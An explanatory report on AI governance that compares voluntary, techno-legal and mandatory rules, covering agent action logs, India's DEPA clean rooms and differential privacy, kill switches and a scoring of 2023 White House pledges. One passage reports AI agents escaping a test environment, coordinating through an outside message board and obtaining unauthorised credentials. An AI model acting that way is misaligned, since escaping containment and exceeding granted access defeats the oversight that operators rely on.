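# Techno-legal governance of AI: combining voluntary standards with mandatory measures for high-autonomy systems

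## The three kinds of rule: voluntary, techno-legal and mandatory

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and institutions through which governments and companies try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. A government that wants AI to be safe can use three broad kinds of rule. A voluntary measure is a standard, code or commitment that an organisation may adopt or drop without legal penalty. A mandatory measure comes from a law or a regulator, and breaching it has legal consequences. The techno-legal approach, a term used mostly in Indian policy, builds a legal requirement into a system's design so that the technology carries out the requirement or checks that it is met.

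Many current proposals mix the three kinds of rule. In May 2026 three Chinese authorities issued a joint policy on AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, code or accounts. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) includes all three: filing requirements, testing and product recalls for sensitive sectors; self-assessment and industry self-regulation for entertainment and office work; and research into "embedded rules" that would keep an agent's behaviour lawful. Some people in the Indian industry want a similar split. Shinde (2026), in *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test*, quotes Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, who would leave lower-risk applications under voluntary standards and put high-risk and frontier AI under binding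 requirements.

### Whether a rule binds, and what carries it out

"Voluntary" and "mandatory" describe whether an organisation has to follow a rule, while "techno-legal" describes a rule put into effect by software rather than by staff following a procedure. A techno-legal measure can therefore be either voluntary or mandatory. A company may install a privacy filter because it wants one or because the law requires one, and the filter works the same way in both cases. The Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* of 2025 treat techno-legal measures this way, as support for both regulation and voluntary measures.

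Techno-legal regulation can impose binding duties, although its advocates often present it as a rival to ordinary regulation. The most committed advocate is iSPIRT, a volunteer-run Indian technology think tank. In its *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation 2.0* (2025), the regulator mandates an outcome, such as privacy in AI training, and the developer chooses the technical means of achieving it. iSPIRT also concedes that techno-legal tools may not be suited to assigning liability or enforcing penalties on their own.

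| Question | Voluntary measure | Techno-legal measure | Binding duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | Companies, industry groups, standards bodies, or a government issuing guidance | A lawmaker or the author of a code sets the requirement; engineers turn it into software | A legislature or regulator |
| Who may opt out? | Anyone | Anyone free to use a different system; nobody, where a law requires the measure | Nobody within the law's scope |
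| When does it act? | Before and during the conduct, if staff follow it | Mostly during the conduct, by blocking or recording it | The duty applies beforehand; the penalty usually comes afterwards |
| Who checks? | The company itself, sometimes an auditor it hires | The software, plus whoever audits the software | A regulator or a court |
| What follows a breach? | Lost reputation, certification or business | The action fails or leaves a trace; a penalty only if a law adds one | Fines, orders or liability |

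The voluntary column slightly oversimplifies the legal effect of these rules. Ignoring India's voluntary guidelines has no legal consequences, according to the cybersecurity expert Pawan Duggal, cited in *India charts its own course on AI regulation* (Krishnan, 2025). But a US court deciding a negligence case may use a widely accepted standard to decide what reasonable care required, so a company that ignores a voluntary code could still be held liable.

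The best argument for the techno-legal approach is timing, since penalties mostly come after the harm. An Indian government white paper, summarised by the Independent Directors Databank (2026), recommends building legal obligations into system design, partly because AI systems adapt, scale and cross borders, which "command-and-control" laws alone handle badly. The argument supports adding technical controls to law, but it is much weaker support for replacing law with them, because somebody still has to make a reluctant company install the controls.

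### One rule in three forms: the action log

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to handle loan applications from individuals. The agent reads each application, queries a credit bureau, approves or refuses the loan, and pays out the money if the loan is approved. A rule requires the agent to keep a log of its actions. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, says in *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* that a useful log should show what the agent requested, what actually happened, and which versions of the model and policy were active at the time. The result can differ from the request, for example if the agent requests one payment and the payment system makes two.

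In the voluntary form, the bank signs an industry code that includes keeping the log, and its engineers write the logging software. If they later switch it off to save storage, the bank has broken its commitment but not the law. Governments also issue voluntary guidance. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* advises federal departments to record the name of each tool an agent calls, the time, the outcome and the type of parameters, in a system that the agent cannot change. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, similarly favours tamper-evident logs that give regulators and civil society a live audit trail.

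In the techno-legal form of the rule, the software blocks any loan request that has not been logged. The agent has no direct connection to the payment system, so its request goes to a gateway, which stores a log entry before passing the request on. If the log is down, the loan does not go out. iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation* (2025) describes data-sharing software that already works this way: a request for personal data fails unless it carries a valid consent token. The same text proposes an "AI Chain" in which every inference, meaning each run of a model to produce an output, would be recorded in a shared ledger. Entries would show who ran which model, when and for what kind of operation, but not the content. Any change to an old entry would be visible. The aim is compliance that is "systematically enforced rather than legally suggested".

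Even a perfect log proves only that the agent paid out a loan at 14:03, not that it should have. The gateway also records only the traffic that passes through it, so an agent that bypassed it using another set of credentials for the payment system would leave no entry.

Under a mandatory rule, failing to keep the log is punishable by law. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring of individuals, to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The European Commission has confirmed that the Act's rules for AI systems cover agents. The logging duty applies from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Other articles require the logs to be kept for at least six months, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for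 AI agent logging*.

Article 12 is itself a mixture, because it gives legal force to a design requirement. It is weaker than the gateway because it requires the system to be able to keep a log but doesn't block unlogged actions. It also doesn't require tamper-proof records. The writer at Help Net Security, who is developing a tool to sign agent logs, considers a log worthless as evidence if someone could alter it undetected. This is probably too strong, since courts regularly accept ordinary business records. Still, a bank in a dispute over a refused loan would much rather have a record that it could not have edited.

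Explaining why an agent's behavior changes is harder than logging its actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al., 2026) examines "behavioral drift", the gradual change in how an agent acts once it is running, and concludes that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If this is right, a bank could log every action accurately and still fall short, because the log does not explain why the agent approves loans in June that it refused in March.

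### Agents, autonomy and capability

Definitions of an AI agent are broadly similar. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many governments borrow, describes an agent in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* as a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them somewhat independently, using tools to reach a particular goal. It reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide up a complex task and work on it for long periods. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the Chinese policy defines an agent by its perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution.

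The Canadian guide illustrates degrees of autonomy with the example of scheduling a meeting. At level 1, the software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At level 2, it drafts an invitation for approval. At level 3, "high autonomy", it books the meeting based on a general instruction and notifies the user afterwards. At level 4, it also monitors people's calendars for changes and reschedules within set limits.

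For the purposes of binding rules, a high-autonomy system is one that takes *consequential* actions without a person approving each one. An agent that pays out loans would qualify and one that manages a calendar would not, although both sit at level 3 of the Canadian scale. The Chinese policy divides things more finely, sorting decisions instead of systems. One agent's work can therefore involve three kinds of decision: those that belong to the user alone, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may take by itself.

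A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and laws often define it by the amount of computation used to train it. Frontier status doesn't determine autonomy, since a frontier model may only answer questions without taking actions, and an older, less capable model with access to a bank account can be highly autonomous. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer doesn't control downloaded copies, so rules that rely on the developer to monitor or switch off the system are hard to apply to them.

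Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, and each law that uses the term sets its own threshold. It is the usual reason for regulating frontier models, while autonomy is the usual reason for regulating agents. A system can raise both concerns, and the strictest proposals tend to cover systems that do.

### Why autonomy attracts stricter rules

Ordinary regulation assumes that a person controls the regulated activity and can answer for it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that this assumption fails for autonomous AI. The user of an AI agent sets the goal and the agent works out the means, so the user may be unable to foresee or prevent what it does. Legal responsibility for a tool or a human agent generally depends on what someone could have foreseen and what precautions they took. If the user could not have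 foreseen the AI agent's conduct, it is hard to establish what the user did wrong in law.

High-velocity trading moves too fast for a person to usefully oversee each transaction, so the Indian guidelines suggest circuit breakers or other automatic limits. Office software has the same problem on a smaller scale, and the Canadian guide warns that a small mistake can quickly turn into mass emails or bulk changes to records. In one of its examples, an agent meant only to draft replies to the public starts closing people's service requests during a busy period, leaving some people with incomplete service. Staff can reopen those requests, but they cannot unsend a confidential file and may not be able to recover a payment to a fraudster.

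The Canadian guide recommends that a person confirm any action by an agent that sends, publishes or approves something, spends money, or changes a record, unless the likely impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. Without this step, no one reviews the agent's decision before it takes effect. This is a better test than autonomy alone, because it requires confirmation for a loan decision but not for a calendar invitation.

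Reed and colleagues think supervision after the event becomes ineffective as a way to manage risk, partly because nobody can get a reliable account of why the agent acted. A language model will give a plausible explanation when asked, but that explanation may not match what produced the action. Knowledge is also split between the developer, who knows the model's weaknesses, and the bank, which knows how it will use the model.

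Reed and colleagues reject the comparison between a firm that uses an AI agent and an employer who answers for an unpredictable employee. They argue that an agent does not reason as a person does and may have a quite different tolerance for risk from the firm that uses it. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think that those who fear runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, when in practice people can cap an agent's computing power, credit and access, or shut it down.

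Such limits on access are sensible, but they work only if AI systems cannot get around them. Shinde describes an incident in which AI agents broke out of their test environment, coordinated through an external message board and accessed credentials linked to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected model behaviour, including models that acquired unauthorised credentials and communicated between supposedly isolated environments. These cases are a reason not to assume that access limits will hold, though they do not show that a catastrophe is near.

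Human approval can also be unreliable, because people who approve a long run of sensible requests tend to stop reading them, as both Reed and colleagues and the Canadian guide warn. A system can therefore require human approval and still be close to autonomous in practice, and a law that counts approvals would not detect this.

### The four duties

Four duties recur in proposals for systems that act with little supervision or could cause a catastrophe:

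- Mandatory sandboxing would require a developer to test a system in a containment sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the system can reach.
- Independent threat modelling would require someone other than the developer to set out who or what could cause harm through the system, by which route, and what would stop it.
- Training-data traceability would require records that let an inspector follow a model's training data back to their sources and processing steps.
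- A kill-switch protocol would settle in advance who may throttle, suspend or shut down a system, on what grounds and by what means, and how service returns.

Support for controlled testing, kill switches, independent scrutiny and traceability comes from different groups. The Canadian guide advises public servants to use controlled testing and a kill switch external to the agent. In the UK, some MPs want a legal power to halt AI that threatens lives, essential services or national security, according to Okoone's *MPs propose establishing a legal “kill switch” for rogue AI systems*. Testing specialists press hardest for independent scrutiny. Padmanabhuni, for example, wants a regulator that can demand tests and delay a release. The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn the UK's AI Security Institute into a regulator with binding safety rules for models above certain computing thresholds.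 The keenest supporters of traceability are the techno-legal advocates at iSPIRT, whose AI Chain would record the dataset behind each action.

No single law or published proposal seems to contain all four as binding duties. The Indian guidelines use similar terms, including sandboxes, audits, dataset provenance tools and circuit breakers, but do not make them a binding set. Their sandboxes are also regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which a regulator relaxes or clarifies the rules for a limited time, and a company can take part in one without isolating its system. The Chinese policy provides for testing and recalls in sensitive sectors, but it aims to trace an agent's behaviour rather than the history of its training data.

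## Writing legal requirements into technical systems

The guidelines that the Government of India published in November 2025 describe an approach in which "digital architecture enforces what law requires". A payment gateway that holds back any unlogged loan is a small example of this approach, which the government would like to apply on a much larger scale.

The committee that drafted the guidelines recommends using techno-legal measures selectively, where the regulatory objective is clear, as in data protection or non-discrimination, and where many people are likely to benefit. It thinks these measures work best when they have already been tested. Its examples are tools that show where content came from, privacy protection during AI development, and transparency in automated decisions that affect someone's life or livelihood.

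India has an unusual amount of public software to build on, including Aadhaar, the national digital identity system, and UPI, a mobile payment system. A rule built into either would reach everyone who uses it. Sinha (2025), in *India’s New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, thinks the government views all emerging technologies as extensions of its digital infrastructure, and finds its AI governance guidelines very light on accountability and liability. iSPIRT favors relying on software because India doesn't have thousands of judges to rule on AI harms or enough auditors to verify compliance. This is a serious argument in a country of 1.4 billion people, though someone still has to hear complaints from people whom the software wrongly blocks.

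In January 2026 the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, which advises the government on science, extended the approach to the whole life of an AI system in a white paper. The law firm AMLEGALS, in *Top 14 Insights from “Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance”*, counts five stages, starting with data collection and data protection. DSCI's *Summary of Office of PSA's Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance* (2026) mentions privacy-enhancing technologies and AI firewalls among the controls, and Vision IAS's *White Paper on ‘Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework’* (2026) adds synthetic data and machine unlearning. These tools do different jobs at different times:

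- Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones, and a developer can use them instead of personal data before training starts.
- Privacy-enhancing technologies limit what anyone can learn about individuals while a model trains or runs.
- An AI firewall screens what goes into a running model and what comes out.
- Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data from a model that has already learned from them.

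Unlearning is by far the least mature of these. *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy*, by volunteers at the think tank iSPIRT, describes it as an unsolved problem unless the developer retrains the entire model, which can cost millions of dollars.

The white paper also acknowledges difficulties, which Vision IAS lists as the tension between privacy and performance, the need to keep a system accurate while it complies, alignment with other countries' rules, and the difference between an AI system's users and its subjects. In a bank, for example, the loan officer uses the system and the applicant is its subject, so a privacy notice on the loan officer's screen does not help the applicant.

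### From consent to audit record

The most developed Indian example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, or DEPA. iSPIRT conceived it in 2016, and its first working version, the Account Aggregator system for financial data, launched in 2021. Suppose Asha wants a loan from one bank but has her salary paid into another. DEPA, in its current form, would handle her data in five steps:

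1. An intermediary called an Account Aggregator asks Asha whether the lender may use her transaction records.
2. If she agrees, her consent becomes a machine-readable token that states which data it covers, for what purpose and for how long. It might cover six months of transactions, for one loan decision.
3. Her own bank's software checks the token and releases only the data that the token covers.
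4. The data go into a sealed computing environment, where the lender's credit model processes them. Only the result comes out.
5. The system records the permissions and the processing so that an auditor can check them later.

The original system had no step 4. Once the lender had Asha's records, neither she nor her bank could see whether it was only calculating a credit score or also profiling her to sell her insurance. The lender might also keep the records longer than she had agreed. The newsletter Ex Machina noted in November 2024 that the Account Aggregator system had put most data protection principles into code, except use limitation, the rule that data should be used only for the stated purpose.

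iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing* describes the attempt to fill this gap. The sealed environment, a "confidential clean room", runs in a part of a processor that keeps data encrypted even during use, so neither the lender nor the cloud company hosting the machine can read them. A not-for-profit body called Samyog runs the service that holds the decryption keys. Before releasing a key, the service demands an attestation, which is cryptographic proof from the hardware that the machine is genuine and is running clean-room code that Samyog has approved. If the lender changes the code, the proof fails and the data stay encrypted. The lender's model also cannot store anything once it has processed a record.

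The first live deployment, which is simpler than a loan, lets a financial technology company check whether a customer already has an account at a bank. The customer's details enter the clean room, where software compares them with the bank's list and returns a yes or no. According to iSPIRT, the system handled more than two million such queries in its first two weeks, 99% of them in under a tenth of a second. That is fast enough for everyday business, at least for a simple question.

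This is a fairly strong way of enforcing a purpose, because software that can only answer yes or no cannot return a spending profile. The clean room cannot control how the company uses the answer, though, and the company could use a "yes" for marketing. An attestation also proves only which code ran, not that the code was lawful. If Samyog's reviewers misunderstood an unlawful program and approved it, the hardware would still confirm that the approved program was running.

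### Training on many people's data

A bank that applies a finished credit model to Asha is doing inference, not training. Legal 500's *MeitY's DEPA Framework For AI Training* (2026) explains that the value of training comes from patterns across a large population rather than from any one person's record. Asking several million people for consent, and tracking who has withdrawn it, is also much harder than asking Asha about one loan.

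DEPA's training version therefore relies on electronic contracts between institutions. These machine-readable agreements state who may use a dataset, for what purpose and under which privacy conditions, and the software carries out those terms. iSPIRT gives the example of three pharmaceutical companies working on the same rare disease. Each has trial data on a few hundred patients, too few to train a good model, and none wants to show its data to a competitor. Each company uploads encrypted data to a clean room, which decrypts the data only after checking that the contract's conditions hold. The software then joins the datasets and trains a model, which leaves the room with its logs but without the patient records.

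Even a model trained in a secure environment can memorise some of its training data and later reveal them to anyone who asks the right questions. DEPA uses differential privacy to limit this. The software published in iSPIRT's *DEPA for Training* includes differentially private training, with demonstrations on Covid-19 records, brain scans and credit risk. Its developers describe the code as work in progress and warn against using it in production.

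Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise during training, so that the result would be almost as likely without any one person's data. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains Asha's record and the other does not. Let M be the training procedure and S any set of possible results. M is differentially private if, whichever of the two datasets comes first,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

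Including Asha's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718. The parameter ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller value means more noise and more privacy. Many practical systems also allow a small term, delta, which slightly loosens the guarantee.

Suppose an attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Asha's record was in the training data, and then studies the finished model. With delta at zero, epsilon sets a ceiling on how confident the attacker can become:

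| Epsilon | Largest change in probability (e^ε) | Highest possible confidence that Asha's record was included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% |
| 10 | about 22,000 times | 99.995% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks are usually less effective. The University of Washington's *Preserving the privacy of AI training data* reports that guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, treats an epsilon below 1 as generally low-risk, while many real systems use values between 1 and 10. Some experiments suggest that even an epsilon of 3 gives meaningful protection against attackers trying to find out whose data a model used. At 10, the mathematical guarantee alone provides almost no protection.

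Each use of the data uses up part of the budget. By the simplest accounting, ten rounds of training at an epsilon of 0.1 use a total of 1, so a clean room with a limit of 1 would block an eleventh. A computer can enforce a legal limit written this way exactly, but the limit is easy to misread. If Asha has five records in the data and the system protects each record separately, her guarantee weakens to five times epsilon. Differential privacy also hides only her contribution. If the model learns that people in her line of work often default, that pattern can still count against her, whether or not she was in the training data.

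The noise also makes models less accurate, and the Indian guidelines acknowledge that privacy-enhancing technologies can reduce performance on some benchmarks. The loss is usually worse with small datasets, where each person's record affects the model more and takes relatively more noise to hide. iSPIRT's rare-disease example, in which each company has only a few hundred patients, is therefore a hard case for the method.

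### The ministry's draft framework

At the end of October 2026, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released a draft handbook, *DEPA for AI Training*, prepared with iSPIRT. Abrar reports in *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* that the ministry wants to end a "data deadlock" in which hospitals, banks and public agencies hold useful data that startups and researchers cannot get. The handbook's projection of a potential $500 billion gain for India's economy by 2030 should carry little weight until some pilots have run.

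Lexplosion's *MeitY Introduces Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture (DEPA) For AI Training* (2026) describes checks before and after training. Participating organisations register and prove their identity. Data holders classify each dataset as open, registered or restricted, remove personal identifiers, then encrypt the data and tag them for tracing. A developer states the intended use, and the contract software compares the request with the data holder's policy. After training, the model must pass tests for bias, security, robustness and explainability before any deployment, including a pilot. High-risk applications also require large-scale safety testing.

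The draft offers two ways of sharing data. The stricter one allows developers to work only inside the secure environment, while the looser one lets them download data that the data holder has anonymised. The looser option is hard to reconcile with the handbook's warning, which Abrar quotes, that simple anonymisation fails because people can be re-identified. It also gives up most of the techno-legal approach, since the software can't enforce a purpose or a privacy budget on a downloaded file.

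The handbook is a draft open to recommendations, not a statute. EdexLive's *MeitY unveils DEPA framework for AI training* notes that the handbook leaves existing duties under India's data protection law in place and proposes exploring royalties or access fees to encourage institutions to share data. Joining is therefore voluntary, and a developer with enough data of its own can train a model without using the system.

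If a developer does join, a government authority would certify its models and could suspend or revoke activities that break the rules. Advance permission that the state can withdraw is very close to a licence, and a startup that needs hospital records might have no other way to get them. If a regulator or government buyer later required the certificate, the framework would become a licensing system without a licensing law. Companies have good reason to worry about this. iSPIRT itself has criticised certification regimes for the costs they impose on new innovators, comparing them with the clinical trials that exhaust small drug companies. Its volunteers now argue that shared infrastructure will lower the cost of safety for small companies. That could be true of the clean rooms, but the cost of the model tests depends on how demanding they are and who pays for them, and it would burden a startup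 much more than a large bank.

In Mint's *India's new AI-training framework is a repeat of old mistakes*, the lawyer Rahul Matthan argues that DEPA's main achievement was to let individuals decide who could use their data, and that the training framework gives this decision to the institutions holding the data. He had supported clean rooms as a way to enforce consent, not replace it. He also points out that the minister's foreword calls the framework "consent-based" and "user-controlled", while the handbook is based on the premise that individual consent is impractical at scale.

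iSPIRT replied with a case from Canada. In 2004 a stroke registry required hospitals to get each patient's consent before including their records. Among patients who consented, 6.9% died in hospital; among those who did not, the figure was 21.7%. The resulting data badly under-represented the sickest patients, and a model trained on them would have learned a misleadingly hopeful picture of strokes. This is good evidence against requiring everyone to opt in. It is weaker evidence for giving patients no say at all, because a registry could include people by default and let them opt out.

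The two sides also disagree about whether iSPIRT's approach is new. Matthan notes that Finland passed a law in 2019 requiring secure environments for some uses of health data, and that the UK made them the default for accessing National Health Service data in 2022. iSPIRT answers that its contribution is the combination, with open standards that any hospital or developer could use. Without such standards, it says, the 71 institutions in a well-known brain-tumour project needed years to negotiate their agreements. Their model achieved more than 99% of the accuracy expected from pooled data. This result is encouraging for approaches that leave data where they are, but the comparison doesn't measure how much differential privacy would reduce accuracy.

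Matthan's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a developer may need a dataset only once, and the handbook does little about what happens to the model afterwards. The drafting committee for the guidelines had already conceded that DEPA's training system has a limited role in governing a model's later effects, and recommended adding audits for bias, transparency rules and sector-specific regulation. iSPIRT responds that the electronic contracts could measure each use of a model and share the proceeds with the people whose data trained it. This would help with payment, but it wouldn't stop a lender from using a lawfully trained credit model to treat applicants unfairly.

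### Which rules software can enforce

iSPIRT gives a clear test for when a policy can become software: its rules must be "unambiguous and computable", and any exceptions must be written down too. An expiry date passes easily, since the software only has to compare two dates. A permitted purpose passes if someone first turns it into a list of allowed programs and outputs, as in the clean room that answers yes or no.

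A legal duty of "reasonable care" cannot be fully written into software. Suppose a fraudster takes over a customer's account and the bank's AI agent pays him a loan. To decide whether the bank was careless, a court would ask what it should have foreseen, what better precautions would have cost and what other banks were doing. An engineer could instead write a checklist for the software to enforce, perhaps with a second identity check and a delay before paying a new account. But if the bank had ignored an employee's warning about a new kind of fraud, it would still have been careless, even if the software had enforced the checklist perfectly.

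Copyright has the opposite problem, because code can be stricter than the law. iSPIRT praises a platform from the company Musical AI that restricts the training of music models to licensed works and links each output to the original artist or song. A computer can check whether a licence exists, but Indian copyright law also permits some unlicensed uses, including certain private research, and these exceptions depend on the circumstances. A system that accepts only licensed music avoids the difficult question of whether an exception applies by blocking all unlicensed uses, including some lawful ones. This may be a sensible choice for a company, but it would be more troubling if the state required it.

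Fairness requirements can be only partly written into technical systems. iSPIRT proposes that a clean room automatically calculate the demographic make-up of each dataset and compare it with a baseline set by regulators. This would catch a medical dataset with hardly any women in it, but it would miss years of unfair refusals in a lending dataset that has the right share of women, and a model trained on that data would learn to repeat them.

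In each case someone, possibly an engineer, has to translate a legal idea into a number or a list. The clearest example is epsilon. India's data protection law doesn't give a value for it, so whoever chooses between 1 and 8 decides how much privacy people get. iSPIRT replies that its software would implement only specific, measurable requirements that regulators and courts have already defined. This is hard to reconcile with its wish for regulators to set only the outcome and leave the method to developers, because a rule that gives developers more freedom also leaves them to decide more of what it means.

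iSPIRT's practical answer is to attach metrics to every outcome, review the metrics regularly and audit the systems. This seems right, and it would work better if the regulator also published the parameters and approved them. A patient group can't object to an epsilon of 8 if nobody tells it the number. iSPIRT also concedes that current technology may be unable to prevent every excessive or off-purpose use of data in AI, and proposes tests that would detect violations afterwards. For those rules, the techno-legal approach loses much of its advantage over ordinary law, since it too would act after the event.

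A system built for one purpose can also be a poor fit for another. The January 2025 draft of India's guidelines suggested giving everyone in the AI supply chain a permanent digital identity, modelled on DEPA's consent records, so that courts could trace who was liable for a harm. In *Comments Submitted on the ‘Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development’*, Dadhich, Piotti and colleagues objected that consent records were not designed for this, and warned of damage to existing data protection arrangements. iSPIRT has since separated liability tracking from consent records and assigned it to its proposed AI Chain, but acknowledges that companies outside the AI Chain could ignore it.

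### Agents that refuse to break the law

The methods described so far put legal rules into the infrastructure around an AI system. Some legal scholars propose putting them into the system itself. A "law-following AI" would be an agent designed to refuse illegal actions, even when the person it works for orders them. China's policy on agents includes research into a similar idea, "embedded rules".

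Suppose a manager tells the bank's loan agent to reject applicants of a certain religion. The gateway would let every rejection through, because it only checks that each one has a log entry. A law-following agent would recognise the instruction as unlawful discrimination and refuse it. A language model can also read a statute or a court judgment, so it can at least try to apply a standard such as reasonable care, which ordinary code can't do.

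Hardware can prove that a clean room is running approved code, but nothing comparable can prove that a language model will refuse the next illegal request. A user may get the model to treat a fraudulent payment as legitimate. The model may also misinterpret the law, or refuse a lawful request because it looks suspicious. Laws differ between countries, and lawyers disagree about what many of them mean, so in training the model, its developer would decide questions that courts have left open. The worry about engineers interpreting the law is therefore greater here than with DEPA, where an outsider can at least inspect the contract terms and the value of epsilon.

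A bank could reasonably use both. The gateway would enforce the rules that software can check, such as the expiry of Asha's consent, whatever the agent concluded about them. The agent's refusals would add some protection against orders that satisfy every coded rule but are still illegal. When the agent could not tell whether an order was lawful, it would hold the action and ask the bank's lawyers.

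## Voluntary standards and whether companies keep them

The bank can hold doubtful orders for its lawyers to review even if no law requires it. It could adopt the practice as an internal rule, commit to it in an industry code, or show it to an auditor as part of a certified management system. Voluntary measures differ greatly in what they require of a company and in whether anyone outside the company checks.

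### What each kind asks of a company

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI rather than how it builds a model. A bank that adopts it writes an AI policy, names the people responsible for each system, assesses the risks and the effects on customers, audits itself, and has senior managers review the results. It also goes through a list of controls and explains in writing why it has left any out. A certification body can then inspect this work and issue a certificate. If the bank uses an AI agent to decide on loans, the certificate is evidence that the bank has a process for finding unfair refusals, but not that the agent's decisions are fair.

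NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is free, offers no certification, and divides the work into four functions. For the loan agent, "govern" means deciding who is responsible for it, "map" means identifying whom its refusals could hurt, "measure" means testing how often it makes mistakes and for which applicants, and "manage" means deciding what to fix first. The framework sets no acceptable error rate, so two banks could both follow it carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same agent.

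Industry codes and technical standards can be much narrower, which makes them easier to check. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for attaching signed information about a picture's origin to its file. Anyone with the right software can see whether a file carries this information. Under self-certification, the cheapest option, a company declares that it meets a standard and nobody inspects. This is fine when the stakes are low, but it doesn't prevent a careless company from making the same declaration as a careful one.

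A safety framework is a developer's own set of rules about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains that the company tests each model for abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promises not to release a model that is too risky until sufficient protections are in place. Other leading developers followed with their own frameworks.

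Companies also make promises directly to governments, usually in a short public list. The White House, the G7, Canada and the hosts of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul have all collected such promises.

### How India tries to make voluntary measures stick

To avoid burdensome regulation while the industry is young, India's guidelines rely on inducements. Companies that adopt good practices could get access to regulatory sandboxes, certification, technical help and investment.

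These incentives will appeal to different companies. A bank may value a sandbox, where the regulator agrees to relax some rules, because financial regulators could otherwise object to its loan agent. A company whose chatbot doesn't need regulatory approval has little to gain from one. Certification is more useful to a small firm selling to cautious customers than to a well-known one. Technical help could come from the new AI Safety Institute, which drafts standards and carries out safety tests.

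Investment could be the most powerful inducement, but only if it comes with conditions. The Indian government is already expanding the supply of computing power through its IndiaAI Mission, with the stated aim of making AI affordable for every researcher, student and innovator. If a startup gets subsidised computing whether or not it follows a safety code, the subsidy gives it no extra reason to follow the code.

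The timetable is also awkward. The Government of India lists voluntary commitments as a short-term priority, and common standards and pilot sandboxes as medium-term ones. The first companies to commit would therefore do so before they had a common standard to follow or a sandbox to enter.

The committee adds that some baseline measures may become mandatory as the industry matures, with sectoral regulators enforcing them. That prospect may persuade more companies to follow the standards than the inducements do. A bank that expects its regulator to require action logs in a few years has reason to build them now, while it can still choose the design.

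### Scoring the 2023 White House pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies.

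The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an extract from the original text. One indicator is whether outsiders red-team the company's models (attack them to find weaknesses), and another is whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. For every company and indicator, two researchers independently searched what the company had published by the end of 2024 and awarded a point if the documents showed that it had done what it promised. The two agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

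The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the trained parameters that would let a thief run a copy of the model. Eleven of the 16 got no points, and none got full marks. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is consistent with these scores. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. No company got the point for helping citizens understand what AI can and cannot do.

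The commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images had the highest average score, 92%, but this is inflated because companies that make neither got the points automatically. Without this commitment, the overall average would be about 47%.

The scores are based on published evidence of what companies do. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good security reasons for not disclosing how it guards its model weights, so some of the true scores could be higher. But the scoring was generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

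It is also hard to tell whether the pledges changed what companies do, because the study did not measure their practices before they signed. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, but they would want to advertise that anyway. The first seven signatories scored far better than the next eight, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the first group's existing business practices were closer to the commitments.

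After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked the 16 companies that had signed the pledges whether they would keep them. Only some said they would, according to *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection said its commitments remained in place, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

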